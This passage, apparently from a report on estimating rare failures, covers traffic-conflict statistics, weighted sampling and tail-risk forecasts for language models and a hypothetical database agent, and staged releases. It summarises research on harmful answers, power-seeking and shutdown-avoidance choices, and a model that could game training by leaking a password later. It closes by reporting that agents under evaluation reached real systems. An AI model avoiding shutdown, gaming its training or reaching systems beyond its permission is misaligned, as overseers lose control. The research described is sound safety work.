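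There are two ways to choose the data, which *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes. Engineers can divide the observation period into equal blocks, such as hours, and keep the most extreme conflict from each. Or they can keep every conflict beyond a threshold. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) takes the second route and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the conflicts. This gives the chance that a conflict comes at least x seconds closer to a crash than the threshold as

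(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero the expression becomes e^(−x/σ).

Suppose cameras film a junction for 100 hours and record 400 conflicts with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. Engineers fit a σ of 0.15 seconds. A crash has a time to collision of zero, which is 1.5 seconds below the threshold, so the forecast number of crashes per 100 hours is 400 times the formula's value at x = 1.5.

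| Shape ξ | Forecast for the junction |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | no crash, ever |
| −0.05 | one crash in 30 years |
| 0 | one in 5,500 hours (about 8 months) |
| 0.05 | one in 830 hours |
| 0.1 | one in 256 hours (about 11 days) |

With 400 conflicts, chance leaves ξ uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the data hardly distinguish the top row from the bottom. In practice σ would change along with ξ, which narrows the range a little. The cameras would have to run much longer for the forecast to be useful.

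More filming does not help if the curve stops applying before it reaches zero. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* assumes that the process is "sufficiently smooth to enable extrapolation to unobserved levels". Drivers in near misses have usually seen the danger and braked late. But some crashes involve a driver who was looking at a phone and never braked, and these crashes may not lie on the same curve.

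Researchers can test this assumption against police crash records. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko used the method to relate right-angle crashes at urban junctions to the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. They made their estimate without crash records, so those records can be used to check it. According to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts*, such methods have predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models fitted to past crashes. However, that paper uses conflicts from simulated traffic, so its forecasts also depend on simulated drivers making the same mistakes as real ones.

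The database company would struggle to use the method on deletions. A record either has a working backup or it doesn't, so there is no equivalent of time to collision.

### Testing the risky cases more often

If the company knows which actions are dangerous, it can concentrate its testing on them. Suppose it believes that only merges and account closures, which make up 1% of all actions, can cause an unrecoverable deletion. It takes 30,000 such cases from its archive and has the agent handle them on the duplicate database, which takes 15 days at the usual pace. If the agent makes no unrecoverable deletions, the rate among these risky actions is at most 1 in 10,000. Because they are 1% of all actions, the overall rate is at most 1 in a million. An ordinary shadow run would take 1,500 days to establish the same limit.

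The result holds only if the other 99% of actions are safe. Suppose that correcting a country code occasionally triggers a privacy rule that erases the customer's record, so that one "safe" action in 50,000 is an unrecoverable deletion. The overall rate is then about 2 in 100,000, which is 20 times the bound the company calculated and twice its original limit. Testing another million merges would not reveal the problem, because the corrections cause these deletions.

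The company could fall back on its 150-day shadow run, which contained 297,000 clean actions of the supposedly safe kind. These bound the risk from that kind at 1 in 100,000 of all actions, so the overall bound is no better than it was before the 30,000 extra tests. To support a bound of 1 in a million without assuming anything about the supposedly safe 99%, the company would need almost 3 million clean actions of that kind.

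A better design tests both groups and corrects for the imbalance. Each failure gets a weight equal to its group's share of real use divided by the group's share of the tests. Suppose risky cases make up 1% of real use but half of 60,000 tests. A failure among them has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure among the other cases has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by 60,000. Statisticians call this stratified sampling when the cases fall into groups, and importance sampling when each case has its own weight.

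Three failures among the risky cases give an estimate of 1 in a million. A single failure among the others raises it to 34 in a million, because that failure counts as much as 99 risky ones. If the country-code fault exists, the test has a 55% chance of missing it, and the company would then report about a twentieth of the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. When testers rarely sample a kind of failure that matters in real use, its weight becomes very large, and the estimate varies widely or collapses.

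The best-known use of the idea is in driving. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around a vehicle under test, and corrected for how rarely people drive that way. They removed the uneventful stretches from the training data so that the simulated cars learned only from critical moments. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among this virtual traffic. They reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. If that speed-up applied to deaths, the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock called for would shrink to between 88,000 and 8.8 million.

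The weights in such a test come from a model of how people normally drive. A hazard that the model leaves out, such as a mattress on the road, never appears in the test, so the estimate doesn't account for it. Researchers have since applied the same method to language models, where the normal frequencies are easier to get because a language model calculates the probability of every word it writes.

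### Weighted sampling from language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They fed three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) from eight specified distributions. The "failure" was that the model chose one particular token as the next. They selected tokens whose true probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they knew from running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method had to estimate these probabilities from 65,536 runs, in which the token would hardly ever appear under ordinary sampling.

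They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token and weighted each one to correct for the search having favored it. The other approach did not need to find such inputs. Its main version recorded 65,536 sets of the model's internal activations (the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer), split each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial sets. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

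Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero. Combining the parts tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts may not be independent. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models, but the older one could still score better when they penalised underestimates heavily.

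The second approach is worth pursuing because some failures may be almost impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy if the output is treated as random. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that no search for bad inputs can be thorough enough to rule out catastrophic behaviour, so developers need estimates that don't depend on such a search.

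Choosing one token is very different from deleting a database. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied full answers from larger models. They first showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it answered each 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

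To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding the average difference in activations between safe and unsafe examples to the model's activations as it wrote. They then weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's, so an answer that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often counts for a thousandth. With 1,000 weighted answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Five hundred answers could be enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

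Angell and colleagues checked the method only down to about that level. They left out requests for which none of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, because they had nothing to compare the estimate with. For one request, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by sampling.

Such a figure, however precise, would also be a poor guide to real use, because customers word the same request differently and the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. One request had a 1.3-in-10-million chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, while its worst rewording had a 28% chance, about 2 million times higher.

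The unsafe version may also fail in different ways from the original, the same problem as with the "safe" 99%. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* blends a model with an unsafe one and extrapolates back to the original. A commenter imagined an original model whose usual insult was "buffoon" and an unsafe one that preferred "numbskull". Blending in more of the unsafe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation estimates the frequency of the wrong insult. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort to half-written answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. They still need a signal of where an answer is heading, which they take from the model's activations.

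A company that rents its model through a supplier's service can't see those activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the prompts and the answers. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. Each round keeps the worst tenth of the answers and varies the prompts that produced them, so five rounds reach answers with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 tests. The method works here because answers can be too long by different amounts, which lets each round select worse ones. If a deletion comes without any milder warning, there are no intermediate answers to select. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues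 say that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A language model's probabilities also provide a measure of closeness to failure, which extreme value theory requires and the database company lacked. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, uses the probability that a given query produces the failure. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure will usually pass a test, but it is much closer to failing than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

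They calculate this chance, p, for every query in a small sample, convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of queries expected after release. A straight line means that if the highest p is written as 10^−k, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides k by the same factor.

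Suppose the company calculates the chance of an unrecoverable deletion for each of 1,000 requests. One request in 100 has a chance above 10^(−8), and one in 1,000 has a chance above 10^(−6). The exponent shrinks in size from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast assumes it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold step in rarity.

| One request in | Has at least this chance of a deletion | Source |
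|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | sample |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | sample |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | forecast |

The company would get this warning from a sample in which it would almost certainly see no deletion.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results on much larger sets of the remaining requests. They measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word within it, because this can be calculated directly from the model's probabilities. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample.

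| What they forecast | Typical error | Baseline's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 50 times | 250 times |
| The share of queries above a set chance, from 1,000 queries | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| The chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 300 times |

These are averages on a logarithmic scale, and the first is worse than the typical case. Forecasts of the highest chance were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The method underestimated that chance 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so its errors tend towards caution.

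In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest chance of this were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 standing instructions. When no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of how many would do so were typically off by a factor of 11.

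All of these tests drew the sample and the larger set from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, and their larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the sample. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries but have not tested it at that scale.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the line can fail much sooner. They took real prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection and measured the chance that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050.

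Random variation in the sample usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail curves away from the straight line used for the forecast, the result can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of query is missing from the sample. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while 10 billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. The highest scores in the test then come from ordinary prompts, and extending a line through them won't predict failures on the rare kind.

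Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that the line fits. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A model trained this way could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by giving away the password later in its answer. They checked for this in thousands of longer answers from a larger model and found no leaks after training. But the training needs examples of the rare kind of prompt, so it can't help with a kind nobody has thought of.

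### Agents

Weighted sampling is harder for agents because a failure may depend on dozens of steps. Angell and colleagues explain that testers would have to multiply the weights for each turn together and would also need a model of how the user replies. Suppose an unsafe version is twice as likely as the original to take each of 50 steps that lead to a deletion. The weight of that sequence is 1/2^50, or about 1 in 10^15, while a sequence that the unsafe version avoids could have a weight as large as 10^15. A handful of sequences would therefore determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues left agents to future work.

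Schwarzer and Niekum tested a simple agent that had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so a sample of 96 layouts usually included none of them, but a deployment set of 1,920 almost always included at least one. Their training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training to do the task better reduced it by a factor of 15, though their method gained more from a later correction to the forecast. The grid was small enough to calculate the agent's expected loss on each layout exactly, which nobody can do for an agent that works on a customer database.

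*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) proposes a search instead. It lists the sequences of actions that an agent is reasonably likely to produce, has a judge label each one, and reports the share of their total probability that belongs to safe sequences. The search excludes sequences less likely than a cut-off set by the tester, so a perfect score means that every sequence above the cut-off is safe. An agent might still have thousands of ways to destroy a record, each below the cut-off, with a combined probability that matters.

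### How far beyond 1/n the checks go

A method for estimating failures rarer than 1/n is more trustworthy if its estimates match data collected later from a sample large enough to show those failures. The table compares the rarest outcome in each such check with 1/n, where n is the size of the sample used to make the estimate.

| Method | Sample | Reach beyond 1/n | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
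| Near-miss ratio, on Waymo's figures | 183 injury crashes | none | real serious crashes in the same record |
| Extreme values of traffic conflicts | hours or days of traffic | depends on the length of the crash record | real crashes |
| Weighted sampling, Angell and colleagues | 500 answers | about 20 times | 10,000 answers from the same model |
| Weighted sampling, Wu and Hilton | 65,536 inputs | up to 15,000 times | 4.3 billion inputs to tiny models |
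| Highest-scoring queries, Jones and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 queries | up to about 1,000 times | more queries from the same source |
| The same forecast, Schwarzer and Niekum | 250 real prompts | 8 times, and too low | 2,050 prompts from the same collection |

Only the road methods have been checked against records of real harm. For traffic conflicts, comparing a week of filming with three years of police reports would test a forecast over a period about 150 times as long as the filming. The checks on language models used larger samples from the same source, so they could not reveal errors that come from new kinds of users or from failures that graders overlook. OpenAI compared its replay study with real use, but that study counted failures and did not extrapolate to unseen ones. Feng and colleagues' large speed-up reduces the test driving needed, but it does not show that forecasts of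 such rare crashes came true on public roads.

The stricter managers' limit of 1 in 10 million is 33 times smaller than 1/n for a 150-day run. That gap is modest compared with others in this table, but Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were already too low at a factor of eight. A high estimate is still useful to the company because it usually points to particular requests that staff can examine and engineers can try on the duplicate database. A low estimate gives them nothing to examine, and it may be low only because the sample lacked the kind of request that causes the damage.

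## Failures that no feasible trial would observe

Suppose the database agent passes its trial by proposing 300,000 changes without an unrecoverable deletion. The company can then conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. This is the bound the managers asked for, but most of the expected harm may still come from events too rare to appear in the trial. That part of the expected harm is called **tail risk**. It can be large because customers will use the agent far more than the company tested it, because the agent can fail in many different ways, or because a few failures do more damage than all the others combined.

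### A small trial and a large deployment

Suppose the supplier sells the agent to 137 companies of the same size, which together give it about 100 million actions a year. At the upper bound, the agent would make 1,000 unrecoverable deletions a year. Each company would still have about seven, the number the first company's managers agreed to accept, but the supplier or a regulator has to consider all 1,000.

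After n actions without a failure, the upper bound on the average number of failures in the next N actions is 3N/n. The actual trial covered 0.3% as many actions as the first year of deployment, so the bound for that year is 1,000 failures. Lowering it to three would require a trial with as many actions as the year's deployment, which one company would need 137 years to collect.

The true failure rate may well be lower than the bound, but the trial provides little evidence of whether it is. An agent that fails once in a million actions would probably pass the trial, and would make 100 unrecoverable deletions a year across the 137 companies. An agent that fails once in 10 million actions would almost certainly pass, and would make ten such deletions a year.

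OpenAI accepts the same limit for its replays of past conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million, but a service with a billion conversations would produce about a hundred such failures. To find them, OpenAI relies on targeted analysis and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These searches can find a failure that the replay would miss, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate.

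### Many kinds of rare failure

Engineers usually hope to make a system safer by repairing whatever goes wrong in testing. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of failure make up the total failure rate, where two failures are of the same kind if one repair would prevent both.

Suppose the agent's failure rate of 1 in 100,000 actions is the sum of 1,000 kinds of failure, each of which occurs once in 100 million actions. One kind might involve customers with the same name and address, and another accounts with a pending refund. A trial of 300,000 actions contains three failures on average, almost always of different kinds. If the engineers repair all three perfectly, they remove 0.3% of the risk. If the same overall rate came from only three equally common kinds, the trial would have a 63% chance of revealing each one, and the repairs would remove 63% of the risk on average.

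Koopman (2018) made this argument about road hazards in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to NASA engineers. He imagined driverless cars that meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. A billion-mile test, roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world, would contain about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the cars meet each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the cars meet about 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

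The example is invented, and Koopman put a question mark beside his claim that real roads have such a "heavy tail" of rare hazards. Records of real software fall between his two cases. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system whose engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

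A company with enough failures on record can estimate how much of the risk comes from kinds it has not seen. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The **Good–Turing estimate** of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of failures.

The share of recorded failures whose kind occurred only once is a reasonable guess at how often a further failure will be of a new kind. If any one of these failures is taken out of the record, the rest of the record contains no other failure of its kind, so it would count as new.

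In Koopman's example with 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any kind would occur just once in the test, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind that occurred only once. The estimate is then 99%, which is right because the kinds the cars did not meet account for 99% of the risk.

The method needs failures, though, because after a clean run the formula gives 0/0. If the database trial contains three failures, all different, the estimate is 3/3, or 100%. But if there were only three equally common kinds, three failures would all differ 22% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of a long tail. The company could instead apply the formula to the 300 or so milder mistakes in its record. If 240 of them are each the only one of its kind, about 80% of future mistakes will be of a new kind, and the company should not expect fixing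 mistakes one at a time to help much. Severe failures may be more or less varied than mild ones.

Kinds of hazard are also harder to count than they seem. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes hazards that arise from unusual combinations of ordinary things. A car that encounters a person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign should stop and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which are surely in the training data.

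Koopman adds that a fix may fail even when engineers know the problem. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. As a company expands to more cities, its cars also encounter more of the rare situations that its earlier driving missed.

### When a few losses outweigh the rest

So far every failure has counted equally, but an unrecoverable deletion could destroy one customer's record or a million. Koopman compares rare, severe crashes to lottery prizes. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably see no prize of $1 million or more, and would learn nothing about the jackpot, which has odds of 1 in 292 million. They would therefore badly underestimate the average payout.

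Statisticians often describe losses of this sort with a **Pareto distribution**. If the smallest loss is one record, the chance that a failure destroys more than x records is

1/x^α,

where the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. With an exponent of 2, one failure in a million destroys more than 1,000 records. With an exponent of 1.1, about one in 2,000 does.

The average loss is α/(α−1) records. To find how much of it comes from the worst failures, let q be the share of failures that count as the worst. They are the ones that destroy more than q^(−1/α) records, and adding up their losses gives

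q^(1−1/α)

as their share of the total expected loss. For the worst 1 in 100,000 failures and an exponent of 1.1, this is 0.00001^0.091, or about 35%.

| Exponent | Average loss per failure | Share of loss from the worst 1 in 1,000 failures | Share from the worst 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 records | 53% | 35% |
| 1.2 | 6 records | 32% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 3 records | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 records | 3% | 0.3% |

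If the 137 companies together had 1,000 failures a year, a failure from the last column would occur about once a century. With an exponent of 1.1, it would destroy at least 35,000 records. The companies could go decades without such a loss and conclude that their failures were small, even though losses of that size or larger account for more than a third of the expected damage.

A run without losses provides no evidence about the exponent, because the exponent describes how large losses are when they happen. Even a full year with 1,000 losses would leave an estimate of 1.1 uncertain by about 0.07 either way, so the average loss could be anything from about 7 records to 34. At an exponent of 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and each new largest loss raises the observed average again.

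These figures also assume that the same curve holds for losses larger than anyone has seen, which is the usual weakness of extrapolation. Real losses have an upper limit, since no failure can destroy more records than the database contains, and the company can make that limit much lower.

### Limiting what one failure can destroy

The database could block the agent from removing more than 100 records without a person's approval. The next table shows the average loss per failure with losses capped at that limit.

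| Exponent | No limit | At most 1,000 records | At most 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no finite average | 11.0 | 6.8 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a limit of 100, the company no longer needs to know the exponent very well, because the average lies between 2 and 7 records for every exponent in the table.

The company can also make deletions reversible. The database could hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it, and keep backups that the agent cannot reach. If staff and customers notice 95% of the wrong deletions within those 30 days, only 50 of the thousand failures a year across all the companies would be permanent.

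I think these are the best defenses against tail risk, because they restrict what the agent can do, whatever its reason for trying, and so work even on kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. In his NASA talk, Koopman recommends a simple "checker" for robots, much like the small program described earlier that refuses any deletion without a working backup. Designers can keep the checker simple by having it allow only some of the actions that are safe. It will then block some harmless actions, which wastes time but doesn't lose data.

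Such limits have gaps. A limit on deletions must also cover overwriting, or a merge could overwrite thousands of order histories without reaching the limit. No limit can undo an email that has sent a customer's details to a stranger. And a fault triggered by a date could strike all 137 companies on the same morning, destroying 13,700 records even if each company loses only 100. The supplier therefore needs a way to stop every copy at once.

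Cars are harder to restrict than databases, because stopping suddenly can itself be dangerous. Driverless taxi companies therefore let their cars request help from remote workers. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argued that a car needs a way to detect surprises. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge, since machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote worker must also understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and make the right decision. If the database agent recognised 90% of its impending failures, and staff decided 90% of those cases correctly, 19% of the failures would still happen.

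### A release schedule

A **staged release** gives the supplier an alternative to choosing between one company and 137. The system acts on a small, growing share of real cases while people keep counting failures. The schedule below has five 30-day stages after the shadow run, each with as many actions as the whole clean record before it.

| Stage | Companies | Actions | Upper bound at the start | Failures at that bound | Records at risk |
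|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run (150 days) | 1 | 300,000 | – | none take effect | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 300 |
| 2 | 10 | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 3 | 300 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.2 million | 1 in 400,000 | 3 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.4 million | 1 in 800,000 | 3 | 300 |
| 5 | 80 | 4.8 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 3 | 300 |
| First full year | 137 | 100 million | 1 in 3.2 million | 31 | 3,100 |

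The fifth column gives the average number of failures if the true rate is at the bound and nobody stops the release. The last column assumes that each failure destroys the maximum of 100 records. If all five stages pass without a failure, the supplier has 9.6 million clean actions, and the bound on the first full year falls from 1,000 failures to 31. The five stages take five months, while collecting the same evidence in shadow at one company would take 13 years.

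In practice the supplier would pause at the first failure, so a bad agent would do less harm than the table allows. An agent that fails once in a million actions would usually get through the shadow run. It would then first fail after an average of a million live actions, which falls in the third stage. The supplier would lose up to 100 records in that failure, but it would discover a fault that would otherwise have caused about a hundred failures in the first year.

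The schedule works only if the supplier hears about failures in time. A customer may not notice a missing record for weeks, and by then the next stage has begun. If the supplier leaves the latest stage out of the count because its failures may not have been noticed yet, the bound doubles at the start of every stage after the first, and the three possible failures become six. The count is also valid only if the five new companies' cases resemble the first company's. The supplier should pick varied companies for the early stages, when an unexpected failure does the least harm. It also has to keep the same version of the agent throughout, or justify counting the cases an earlier version handled.

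None of this removes the risk of releasing a system before anyone has shown that it is safe enough at full scale. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that authorities could set looser requirements early in a system's working life. They wanted this to be an open social and political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody would be tempted to overstate the technical evidence.

### Confidence from past safe operation

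Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such a release may grow. They calculate the chance of getting through the next period without a failure, given that none has occurred so far, rather than trying to show that the failure rate is below some tiny limit.

The calculation extends Strigini and Povyakalo's earlier work on software that may have no dangerous faults. Let P be the assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the system has none. If it does have some, let y be the chance that they stay hidden throughout the past operation. Over a total period k+1 times as long, they stay hidden with probability y^(k+1). So the chance that they stay hidden until now and then cause a failure, in a next period k times as long as the past one, is y − y^(k+1). Given the clean record, the probability of a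 failure in that next period is

(1−P)(y − y^(k+1)) / (P + (1−P)y).

Because y is unknown, the method uses the value that makes the result worst. When the next period is as long as the past one, that value gives a fault roughly even odds of having stayed hidden so far. Much more frequent faults would have appeared already, and much rarer ones will probably not appear in the next period.

The table gives the prior confidence that Bishop and colleagues require for a 95% chance of no failure.

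| Length of the next period | Prior confidence P needed |
|---|---|
| half the clean record | 72% |
| equal to it | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 10 times as long | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

In the supplier's schedule, each stage is as long as the clean record before it. A supplier that was 82% sure beforehand that its agent had no fault of this kind could start each stage with a 95% chance of completing it without a failure. The first full year is about ten times as long as the record, so the supplier would need to have been 93% sure to have the same chance of completing it. Most of the confidence that an agent will get through a long period without a failure therefore has to come from before the trial. Bishop and colleagues make this point, and say that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

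They also show how adding vehicles shortens the period that past operation can support. In one example, five driverless vehicles run for two years without a mishap in a restricted place, such as a mine. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600 with a P of 92%. The 600 would last a fleet of five ten years, but only ten months if the owner starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the owner instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the supported period stays above 15 months throughout.

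The method suits mine vehicles because they do a limited job in a controlled place, and a simple safety monitor might plausibly have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues would not assume that of a car on public roads. For the first months of road testing, they rely instead on confidence that the accident rate is too low to matter over so short a distance. A decision-maker might be 80% sure that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and want a 90% chance of no accident during the test. These figures would allow one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The approximation holds for about the first million kilometres. An agent built on a language model resembles the road car more than the mine vehicle, unless a simple checker stands between it and the data.

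A single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. Rejecting the argument after one failure is sensible early on but too harsh later, since even an acceptable system will fail with enough use. A system with a tolerable failure rate of 1 in a million actions has about a 10% chance of failing in its first 100,000 actions and a 50% chance by 700,000. Bishop and colleagues did not yet have a method for handling the first few failures.

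They also assume that the system and its use stay the same, though *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists later work on reusing evidence after an update.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also does harm if the existing process is worse than the new one. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Kalra and David Groves, both of RAND, estimates this harm for driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises their model of American road deaths under 500 possible futures.

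In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve with experience, are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on near-perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040 and save 580,000. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers examined. In the short run the result held in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage of the report that Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded a driverless vehicle company, and says that he had no influence on the work.)

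The argument holds only if the cars are safer than human drivers when they go on sale, and Kalra acknowledges that there is no accepted way to establish this before they are widely used. She and Paddock had earlier calculated that showing an improvement of only 10% would take well over 11 billion miles of driving.

Wider use must also make the cars improve faster. The model assumes that they learn from the miles they drive, which is doubtful if their remaining failures are of 100,000 different kinds. The public must tolerate the early crashes, too. Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time to release the cars was between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

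The same figures are a reason to start with a small fleet. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars drove 1% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year. If their developers were wrong and the cars were 10% more dangerous, they would cause about 37 more. That is not trivial, but at 80% of all miles the same mistake would kill about 3,000 people a year. With a small fleet, developers can find out whether their cars are safer without giving up many of the lives that safer cars would save.

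How much the database company loses by waiting depends on how often its staff make unrecoverable deletions. If they make two in every 100,000 changes and the agent makes one, a year's delay leads to about seven extra deletions. If they make none, the delay only takes up their time. The company can't tell which is true unless someone checks the staff's changes during the shadow run as carefully as the agent's.

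### The risk of the trial itself

Any live trial long enough to rule out a failure rate will cause at least three failures, on average, if the system fails at that rate. In the shortest of RAND's trials for driverless cars, that would mean three deaths, and in the trial that measures the death rate, about 96. Human drivers would cause as many deaths over the same distance, so the trial does extra harm only if the car is worse than they are, which nobody knows at the start. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the danger to the public as one reason to test in simulation instead.

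A human supervisor reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Koopman told the NASA engineers later that year that blaming the technology or the driver missed the lesson. Immature technology is bound to fail, and a person watching it alone is bound to lose concentration at times. Before the test begins, the developer therefore has to show that the driver will stay alert and have time to respond.

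A shadow run avoids these dangers as long as the system really cannot act. In 2026 several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached real systems. The database company should therefore give the agent no password that works on the live database, which is safer than giving it one and telling it not to use it. The duplicate database also needs protection because it contains real customers' details. An agent that sent them to a stranger during the trial would do permanent harm without changing any live records.
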